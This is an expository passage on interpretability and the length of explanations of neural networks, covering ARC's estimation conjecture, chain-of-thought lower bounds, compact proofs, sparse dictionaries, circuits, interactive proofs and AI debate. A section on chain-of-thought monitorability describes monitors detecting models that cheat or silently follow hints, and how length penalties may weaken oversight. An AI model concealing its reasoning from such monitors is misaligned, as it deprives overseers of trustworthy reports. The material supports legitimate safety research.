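In its later work, ARC asks for explanations that help estimate how a model behaves on average. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the overall risk by running the model on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who understood this structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the three, which would take about 3 million runs.

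ARC conjectures that every model has an explanation, at most proportional in length to the number of parameters, that lets an algorithm estimate the model's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. Finding the explanation should take about as much computation as training the model. ARC also applies the conjecture to arbitrary programs that run for up to a million steps. The explanation's maximum length is then proportional to the program's length, not its running time, though the constant of proportionality might depend on the number of steps.

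This is compatible with both the hash chain and the 250-cell pattern. One could explain the hash chain by treating its values as coin tosses, which gives good averages without justifying any particular value. For the Game of Life, the estimating algorithm would have to find the pattern itself in the time available.

### A model with 432 parameters

ARC has matched random sampling for some networks with random parameters, but trained networks are harder. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

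The models ARC has studied most take in a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The same parameters process each number, so a longer sequence requires more computation but few extra parameters. ARC measures an explanation by its surprise, in bits. Checking that a parameter is positive, when it could equally have been negative, adds one bit of surprise. An explanation is complete when its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the model.

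For a model with 10 parameters that compares two numbers, the total is about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them;
- 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions of possible inputs;
- 22 bits for two regions in which the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2,048.

From these facts, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They had in effect checked every region separately. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the same method would soon produce an explanation far longer than the list of parameters. For the 32-parameter model, which handles three numbers, they used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every case.

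The next model has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 units do. One of them roughly tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. They extended the idea to build a 22-unit model by hand, which shows one way a network could do the task with 99 percent accuracy. But most of the trained model's other units are densely connected to one another, and the researchers couldn't match them to units in the handmade model, so they couldn't fully explain how the trained model does the task.

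A short explanation may still exist, but the failure shows that finding one can be hard even when the model is tiny and everyone knows what it is supposed to compute.

### Models that write out their steps

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. This text is part of the computation, because each new token becomes input for the next. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only limited sequential computation before it writes each token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, become slightly more powerful if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input size. If the number of steps can be any fixed power of the input size, they can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve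 in polynomial time.

For some tasks, researchers have proved how much writing is necessary. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied parity, the question of whether a string of N bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In their simplified transformers, each attention head, the component that fetches information from earlier positions, attends only to the one position with the highest score. The numbers of layers and heads stay bounded as inputs get longer. Their theorem is:

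**Any chain of thought that computes parity in such a transformer has length Ω(N).**

The notation Ω(N) means that, for some constant c above zero and all large enough N, the longest chain of thought needed for N bits has at least cN tokens. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Fix some of the input bits so that they capture the heads' attention. Each internal state then depends on at most a constant number of the bits that are still free.
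2. Each written token also depends on at most a constant number of free bits. Fix those too.
3. If the number of tokens grows more slowly than N, this uses up only a small share of the free bits. Every token is now fixed, including the answer, but some input bits are not.
4. Flipping one of the free bits changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer is wrong in one of the two cases.

Whether all the bits are ones can depend on every bit, but a single attention head can check this by looking for a zero, without writing any intermediate steps. So the theorem doesn't follow just from the answer depending on every bit. For parity, writing the running parity after each bit is enough, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and found that they could omit about two of every three running parities before the models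 began to fail.

A human reader doesn't need N written steps to see why the answer is "odd", because "There are 251 ones" is enough. The bound reflects how little such a transformer can combine in each step, so it applies to the length of text the model needs rather than the length of an explanation for a person.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, use a different simplification, in which each step can use only a limited summary of the earlier text and a limited number of tokens looked up from it. They prove that three tasks need a chain of thought at least proportional to the size of the input:

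| Task | Tokens needed (at least) | Tokens that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more ones than zeros among n bits? | in proportion to n | n log n |
| Do any two of n numbers, added to the last one, give a multiple of a fixed number? | in proportion to n | in proportion to n |
| Is there a route between two of n places joined by m one-way roads? | in proportion to m | n² |

Other tasks need much less writing. If each item in a list of n points to another item, following k pointers takes about k tokens, however long the list is. But the number of tokens usually has to grow with k. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that no fixed number of written steps is enough for a similar chain-following task, assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits.

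Tomlinson and colleagues also give a general argument that longer computations can need longer chains of thought. An ordinary computer can simulate a transformer in about n² steps per token. So if every algorithm for a problem needs at least t(n) steps, a chain of thought for it needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens. Theorists have proved that, for any power of n, some problems need at least that many steps. It follows that some problems also need chains of thought as long as any given power of n. But theorists have proved almost no useful lower limits on t(n) for specific practical problems.

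The predicted growth also shows up in real models. Tomlinson and colleagues gave the three tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with inputs of size 5 to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing as the inputs grew. It was nearly perfect when it reasoned, and the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number, it was accurate without reasoning and didn't write much more for longer inputs.

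### Shortening the written steps

Models often write far more than they need. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2026) reports shortening the chain of thought by up to 69.4 percent on five tests of mathematics and programming without losing accuracy. The method adjusts a model's internal states to favour concise reasoning, using only 100 pairs of long and short examples. This is consistent with the lower bounds, because a chain of thought that is 69 percent shorter can still grow in proportion to the input.

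A fixed limit on reasoning length eventually lowers accuracy as inputs grow. Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and had it reason openly in exactly 50 or 100 words. Its accuracy on the number-matching and route-finding tasks fell as the inputs got longer. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect even at size 101, but 200 words should also be too few at some larger size.

Pressure to be brief can also change how a model works. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a colleague trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers less when they were longer than other correct answers to the same problem. They asked the original and retrained models to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one. The original model usually recited every word and was right 94 percent of the time, compared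 with 84 percent for the retrained model. In half of its failures, the retrained model had judged whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. Each accuracy figure comes from about 100 attempts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Telling the retrained model to think step by step brought back the word-by-word method.

Shorter reasoning may also give people less to inspect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well one model could detect facts about another model's behaviour, such as cheating or relying on a hint. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and answers, and it worked better still when models reasoned for longer. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warns that changes in training could weaken this kind of oversight. OpenAI is concerned, for example, that limits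 on length encourage models to reason less.

Feron's experiments suggest the opposite. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. They counted the reasoning as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason. The more that training had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often that reasoning was faithful. Short answers tend to be more faithful, but that explains only part of the improvement. For the most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B, differences in length left about 59 percent of it unexplained.

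An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found that length penalties made reasoning less faithful, but it measured faithfulness by searching for words such as "professor". A model can mention a professor's hint, say it will think independently, and then follow the hint anyway. Feron's stricter definition is better for detecting this, but it covers only one kind of behaviour. OpenAI also mostly compared models reasoning at different lengths, while Feron's team changed the models by training them. A model that habitually writes less may put more of the important information into each sentence, even if it would reveal more by writing at greater length.

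The number of written steps is also a poor measure of how much computing a model has done. A larger model does more arithmetic for each token, so it can do more of its computing in internal states that never appear in the text. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing or performs slightly worse, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

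Developers can also ask for extra text only when they need it. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when their original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up reply and not the new chain of thought behind it.

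## What extra length buys: measurements on proofs, dictionaries and circuits

When a model answers follow-up questions, it produces more text, but it is hard to measure how much more of its computation that text explains. Researchers can measure this in small networks by checking an explanation against every possible input, or by removing parts of the network and seeing what still works.

### Proving that a model finds the largest number

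In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues judged explanations by the proofs they make possible. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

A proof here shows that a given model's accuracy is at least some percentage. It consists of a program that calculates the percentage from the model's parameters and a mathematical argument that the program never overestimates the accuracy, whatever the parameters are. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

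The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model.

Shorter proofs depend on knowing how the model works. Its attention head gives each number in the input a weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 10, 20, 30 and 40, the 40 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of the 30. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest number dominates the output.

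The head's output is a weighted average. Gross and colleagues used this fact to prove that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that combine them, which leaves far fewer cases to check. Other, even shorter proofs split the model's calculation into parts and find the worst case for each part separately.

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
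|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47, or 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Find the worst case for each part separately | 2^21, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | 2^21, or 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points, while the next makes it only another 16 times shorter and loses a further 25.

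The last two proofs have about the same length, but one guarantees twice as much. Suppose one part of the calculation depends on x and y, and another on y and z. Taking the worst case of each part separately allows y to have different values in the two parts, which can't happen. If the second part depends mostly on y, we can work out its average for each value of y and move that average into the first part. That leaves only a small remainder to treat separately. Gross and colleagues could tell where this would help because they knew which parts of the model varied with which inputs.

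Even the proofs with 2 million operations have about 250 operations per model parameter. This fits Gross's argument that the number of parameters is the wrong length to start from.

The shortest proofs also replace the model's table of attention weights with a simple rule, in which a number's weight depends only on its size. Gross and colleagues applied the same kinds of proof to all 151 models. Models that fitted the rule better generally got higher guarantees, although the proofs were equally long. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in the guarantees.

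### Small errors that add up

An approximation such as the attention rule leaves errors, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of 0.001 each. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is around 0.1, but if they all have the same sign, the total is 10. A model that scores the right answer 1 higher than any other will nearly always be correct in practice, but a proof can't guarantee this unless it rules out the second case.

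The table of attention weights is the product of several matrices, which are grids of numbers. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole table with a simple rule and make only a small error. To save more operations, they tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial. Multiplying the full matrices would have shown that the errors don't combine so badly, but they were trying to avoid that calculation.

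They speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, the errors would limit short proofs even when researchers completely understand a model's main mechanism. ARC proposes avoiding this limit by estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, though the result is then an estimate rather than a proof.

### Proofs for other small networks

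The transformers that find the largest number have no feed-forward block, the part of a layer that transforms each position's state separately. These blocks are harder to compress because they include a nonlinear step, such as changing every negative number to zero. As Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, ten matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to multiplying by one matrix, so a description needs only that matrix. If there is a nonlinear step between the multiplications, the description generally needs all ten.

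Yip and colleagues studied models that add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the feed-forward block and what comes out, but had to run every input to check the part in between. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in the block computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate an integral with a known formula. This let them prove an upper limit on the block's error without running all 3,481 inputs, using a number of operations proportional to the block's number of parameters. They counted a limit as meaningful if it showed that the error was smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a low standard.

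Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to compute the result of rearranging five objects twice in a row. They turned an earlier explanation and their own, more complete one into proofs of the networks' accuracy. The proofs based on the earlier explanation couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0 percent for any network. Those based on their own guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input.

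Even the new explanation gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks worked differently from the explanation, so the failed proofs had shown them where their understanding was incomplete.

A weak guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, though, because whoever turns the explanation into a proof may do it wastefully. The earlier explanation had described real properties of individual neurons and passed tests in which researchers altered the network and watched the output. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network for which that explanation couldn't be right, and the results still supported it. A tight guarantee is therefore much better evidence than passing such a test.

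*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by any method. But people had to write the proofs for each of these tasks by hand, which isn't practical for a language model.

### Counting bits in a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders can describe the states of real language models without anyone writing a proof. They rewrite a state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count the bits in that list as follows:

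description length ≤ L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

- L₀ is the number of active features.
- B is the number of bits used to record how active each one is.
- D is the number of features in the dictionary, so log₂ D bits are enough to say which feature it is.

Researchers usually train these dictionaries to keep L₀ small. But a smaller L₀ generally requires a larger D for the same accuracy, so the list can get longer in bits even as it gets shorter in features. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of describing a state in GPT-2, with 7 bits for each recorded number:

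| Description | Items listed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 numbers | 768 | 5,376 |
| A dictionary of 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| A dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | about 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but it gets this by multiplying B by log₂ D where the formula adds them. With that figure, the last option would be the longest of the three instead of the second shortest, but the middle option is the shortest either way.

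The comparison overstates the dictionary's advantage, because the dictionary explains only 93 percent of the variance while the other two descriptions lose almost nothing. By the rate-distortion formula, even 768 independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance need only about 1,470 bits for an FVE of 0.93. Most of the reduction from 5,376 bits therefore comes from accepting a less accurate copy. The dictionary's main advantage is that people can try to understand its features one at a time, a property that Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity.

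The bit counts in the table also leave out the dictionary, which takes about 307 million bits (25,000 features, 768 numbers per feature, 16 bits per number). It saves roughly 4,000 bits per state compared with listing all the numbers, so the savings exceed its size after about 77,000 states. The dictionary with one entry per text would never save enough to make up for its size, because it would need more than 10^600 entries. 128 tokens of English carry about 3.7 bits each, so if common texts got shorter codes, that dictionary could describe a state in about 470 bits, compared with 1,405.

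Ayonrinde and colleagues also looked for the shortest description of handwritten digits. They trained dictionaries of different sizes and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. In small dictionaries, the features looked like dots, and it took many of them to describe each digit. In the largest dictionaries, the features looked like whole digits copied from the training images. A medium-sized dictionary gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

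A similar calculation shows when a dictionary should have a separate feature for a combination of properties. Suppose two unrelated properties each occur in 10 percent of states. With one feature for each property, an average of 0.20 features are active per state, and recording which ones are active takes an average of 0.938 bits. Replacing these with features for "only the first", "only the second" and "both" lowers the average to 0.19 active features but lengthens the description to 0.954 bits. Training for sparsity alone would favour the split despite the longer description.

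If the two properties instead occur together in 8 percent of states, the three features take only 0.685 bits. The combination is then common enough to be worth its own entry, just as a new word is worth adding if people use it often.

### What dictionaries miss

The missing 7 percent of the variance might be noise or contain information the model uses. To find out, one can replace the state with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites such a test on one layer of GPT-4. Even with a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10 percent of its training.

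Dictionaries miss, among other things, how features affect one another. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, which are dictionaries that use one list of features to describe several layers at once. The original aim was to produce compact proofs automatically. Knowing which features are active before and after a layer would let a program predict the layer's effect, if it could treat each feature separately. But a neuron responds to the sum of its inputs, so two features may together activate a neuron that neither would activate alone. The program has to count this interaction as an error.

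For a whole model, these errors were so large that the proofs guaranteed nothing, although proofs for a single feed-forward block gave meaningful guarantees. In one small model that writes children's stories, the crosscoder's reconstructions recovered more than 90 percent of the first block's contribution to the model's predictions, but only 13 percent of the last block's. A list of features that looks complete in early layers can therefore omit most of what later layers contribute.

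Training can reduce the interactions. The researchers penalised crosscoders whenever several features contributed to the same neuron, then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token. In one block, this preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full list recovered, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.

Average error can also hide much larger errors on unusual inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated guaranteed upper limits on a dictionary's error for all states in a region around a sentence, which includes versions with some words replaced by synonyms. In GPT-2, these limits rose in later layers. The largest errors the researchers found also rose, so loose calculation wasn't the only cause of the increase.

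They then retrained the dictionary for one GPT-2 layer to perform well across such regions. The guaranteed limit fell by about 90 percent, and the average number of active features by 81 percent, to 13.9. Using fewer features doesn't always increase the error, because the original dictionary may have been a poor compromise for the kind of error being measured.

### How large is a circuit?

A circuit is the set of components that a model uses for a particular task, together with the connections between them. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually hold every other component at its average value and check whether the model can still do the task. The usual score is:

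faithfulness = (performance with only the circuit − performance with no components) ÷ (performance of the whole model − performance with no components)

A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model on the chosen measure. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this test to Llama-3.1-8B on a task of choosing the right verb form, such as "are" after "the parents". About 200 neurons, out of roughly 460,000 at each token position, were enough for a score close to 1.

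Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about the same size as circuits made of dictionary features, though many researchers had expected the neuron circuits to be much larger. Earlier work had measured the output of each feed-forward block, where the neurons' effects are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for ranking neurons by importance closed the remaining gap. A circuit's size therefore depends on how researchers look for it as well as on the model.

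The number of neurons is also a poor guide to how long an explanation would be. Naming 200 neurons takes around 4,000 bits, but the list shows only where the computation happens. Most of the explanation would have to cover what the neurons respond to and what they do. In Llama, about 12,000 constants determine this for each neuron, or about 2.5 million for all 200.

### Models with few connections

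To make each neuron simpler, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few other parts of the network. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen level of accuracy. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Allowing more connections made the circuits more accurate, with no fixed limit to the improvement.

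One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 components and nine connections:

1. One neuron detects quotation marks.
2. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal. It did, and the complete model then closed nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than its score on the inputs used to find it.

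To achieve this simplicity, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also expect circuits for more complex behaviour to be extremely large, and acknowledge that some behaviour in more capable models may have no simple description.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also supports the idea that sparse training makes the parts of a network easier to explain. It reports that many of the remaining connections have an explanation of their own, far more than in ordinary models. But removing connections after training may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that doing this to an image classifier separated its connections into clearer groups but did not shrink the circuits for recognising each class of image.

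### Small circuits that mislead

A search for small circuits can find one that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. About 10 components were enough for one task, which was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name.

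Drori then switched to an absurd task, where the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95 percent of the time.

The choice of which components to keep can itself supply the rule. Choosing 30 components from a network of 10,000 allows about 290 bits of freedom, while sorting the absurd task's ten names into two groups takes at most 10 bits. A commenter on Drori's post explained that a search can remove important components whose effects cancel each other, and so produce almost any result with very few components left.

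Even circuits for sensible tasks could be wrong. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when the genders were the same, although the original model was right 81 percent of the time. Some components also had a different role in the circuit than in the full model.

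Drori set the removed components to zero instead of their average values because this gave smaller circuits. Using the average values might have given more faithful circuits, but the one for matching a pronoun would have had about 100 more components. Drori concludes that researchers shouldn't judge methods only by how small a circuit they find at a given accuracy.

The same problem can affect methods that trace computations through dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin using cross-layer transcoders, a type of dictionary whose features can affect many later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this type of dictionary on an artificial model with a known mechanism. The dictionary could replace a chain of steps with one-step shortcuts that produced the same output. In the Dallas example,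 swapping out Texas changed the answer, which is evidence that the model used the middle step. An explanation without such a test might describe a simpler computation than the model performs.

### Taking the parameters apart

Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 internal parameter matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces that add up to the originals, and they required the resulting explanation to pass harsher tests. Each piece responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. A second network predicts which pieces the model needs at each token.

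About 10,000 pieces were in use, but the model needed an average of only 205 at each token position. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces present. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to do equally well.

| Pieces present | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
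| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8 to 12% |

The range in the last row depends on the cut-off for counting a piece as "needed". Using 2 percent of the pieces gives fairly good predictions, but the last small improvements in loss took most of the model's training.

The complete set of pieces is about as long as the matrices it describes. Each piece has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 pieces have between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. This resembles the estimate that a complete manual for a model would be about as long as the model. An explanation of a single prediction is much shorter, because the 205 pieces at one position contain fewer than a million numbers.

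Bushnaq and colleagues require the model to keep working when they remove the unneeded pieces partly or completely, in any combination. If they tested it only with all the unneeded pieces completely removed, someone could get a perfect reconstruction by inventing a separate piece for every text in the training data, each giving the right output for that text. Every text would then need only one piece, but we would learn nothing from the pieces about how the model works. The invented pieces fail the stricter test because leaving some of them in would disrupt the output for other texts.

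Nobody can test every combination, so a program searches for the most damaging ones. After 20 steps, the model's predictions had changed moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. After 160 steps, the change was about 25. The pieces labelled unneeded can therefore still matter a lot in rare combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think an explanation needs to resist the search perfectly, because the search can exploit random noise that an explanation could reasonably omit, but they want more resistance than this.

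They also compared their method with transcoders, which use a dictionary to describe what a feed-forward block does. In the standard versions of both methods, the pieces from their method gave better predictions than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting the parts. But when they trained both methods for the same goals, neither was consistently better.

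Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the model's computation, and they acknowledge that a short description of its parameters is only a stand-in for that. In one theoretical example, eight separate mechanisms add up to a single piece of the kind their method allows. Treating them as one piece shortens the list, but a reader then has to disentangle the eight mechanisms. The researchers discourage this by penalising pieces that the model uses too often, though they don't know whether the penalty catches every such case.

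A list of pieces also omits how the pieces affect one another at the nonlinear steps. A few parameters can produce a very long computation, as in the program that hashes a word a billion times. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how information flows between pieces for some simple behaviours, such as closing brackets, but they haven't yet explained the interactions themselves.

They suggest that a future version could rank pieces by their effect on the output. A reader could then start with a short, rough explanation and add pieces until it matched the model's full performance.

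### What each experiment counted

These experiments measured different lengths, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Type of length |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | Operations needed to guarantee a level of accuracy | Justification length |
| Sparse autoencoders | Bits needed to list the active features | Message length; the dictionary is part of the translator length |
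| Circuits, including those in weight-sparse models | Components or connections used for one task | Model-explanation length for one behaviour |
| Parameter decomposition | Pieces needed at one token position | Model-explanation length for one prediction |

None of these counts includes the text needed to explain what each feature, neuron or piece does. A researcher took about a day to work that out for each small circuit in OpenAI's sparse models.

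## Checking a long explanation without reading all of it

Spending a day on each circuit is practical for twenty small circuits, but not for a manual of 10 million books. However, nobody would need to read the whole manual if checking a small part were enough to show that all of it was correct.

Checking a randomly chosen part of an explanation doesn't help much if there is only one mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organiser checking a language model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 300 requirements and breaks one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the fault, the organiser must check 285 of them.

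### Spreading an error out

An interactive proof avoids this problem by making a single false claim cause errors nearly everywhere. A powerful prover, which may lie, answers random questions from a much weaker checker. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) explain a standard version in which the prover claims to know the sum of a formula's values over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables. With 50 variables there are about 10^15 combinations, too many for the checker to add up.

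Two variables are enough to show the method. Take f(x, y) = x + y, and keep only the remainder after dividing every result by 101. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 4. Suppose the prover claims it is 5:

1. The checker asks for a formula in x alone that gives the sum over both values of y. The true formula is 2x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4. The prover needs 5, so it sends 3x + 1.
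2. The checker confirms that 1 + 4 = 5, then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say x = 40. The prover's formula gives 121, which leaves a remainder of 20. The true formula gives 81.
3. The prover now has to defend the false claim that f(40, 0) + f(40, 1) = 20. When the checker asks for a formula in y alone, the prover sends the constant 10, because 10 + 10 = 20. The true formula is 40 + y.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 10, but the checker calculates f(40, 7) = 47 and rejects the claim.

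Although the original claim was only about zeros and ones, asking about 40 works because two different straight lines meet at most once, so a false formula disagrees with the true one at at least 100 of the 101 possible values. The chance that the prover's lie goes undetected is at most 2 in 101.

That chance is at most md/p, where m is the number of variables, d is the formula's maximum degree in each variable, and p is the number of possible remainders, which must be prime. For 50 variables, d = 1 and a 128-bit p, the chance is less than one in 10^36. The checker handles 50 short formulas and calculates f once, while the prover must add up all 10^15 values. Adi Shamir used this method to show that a checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, including who wins from a given position in Hex.

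A probabilistically checkable proof is written so that any error shows up in many places, which lets a checker test the text without questioning anyone. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, describe a format in which the checker reads just three bits, chosen using coin tosses. The checker accepts every valid proof, but accepts a supposed proof of a false statement only about half the time. By repeating the check twenty times, the checker reads 60 bits and accepts such a proof about once in a million tries, however long it is. Converting a proof to this format makes it longer. The most compact construction they describe multiplies the original length n by a power of log n.

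### Confidence without understanding

These methods give the checker confidence that a claim is true, but they don't explain why. Radhakrishnan and Sudan give an extreme example. Given a mathematical statement and a limit of 10,000 pages on its proof, a computer can quickly produce three whole numbers, N, L and U. The statement has a proof within that limit exactly when N has a divisor between L and U. The numbers might fill a million pages, but if somebody supplies the divisor, one division confirms the theorem without showing why it is true.

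Zhang and colleagues call this kind of confidence "verifiability without transparency". It requires a claim that is definitely true or false, and checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model answers. The model's clarifications can help a person choose the next check, but they don't count as evidence.

People also make mistakes when they check, so adding checks leads them to reject more true claims as well as more false ones. If a person wrongly fails 1 percent of correct answers, and a single failure is enough to reject the claim, a true claim passes 100 checks only 37 percent of the time.

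### Using an opponent to find the error

The sum-check protocol works because f can be evaluated at x = 40 as well as at 0 and 1, but a question such as "Is this clause in the contract misleading?" has no equivalent extra points at which to evaluate it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about both kinds of proof are false for computations that consult a black box, such as human judgement.

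Debate relies on an opponent instead. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each claim in an argument rests on smaller claims, so the argument forms a tree. If every claim rests on ten others, there are a million claims six levels down. At each level, the opponent chooses a claim to dispute, so the judge follows a single branch and decides only the claim at its end.

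*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work when one AI system has written a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the live system runs.

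*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the judge reads very little. One debater writes down the result of every step in a circuit, and the other points to a wrong step. The judge reads that step's location, its result and its two inputs. For a circuit with s steps, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 43 bits for a trillion steps. But this assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

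That assumption hides a possible advantage for liars, since an honest debater might need far more computing to expose a lie than the liar needed to invent it. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate removes this advantage for one class of problems. Suppose a computation takes T steps, some of which ask a person a question of up to l bits. Up to constant factors, the costs are:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
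| Honest debater's computing | T log T |
| Judge's computing | l log T |
| Human judgements | a fixed number, whatever T is |

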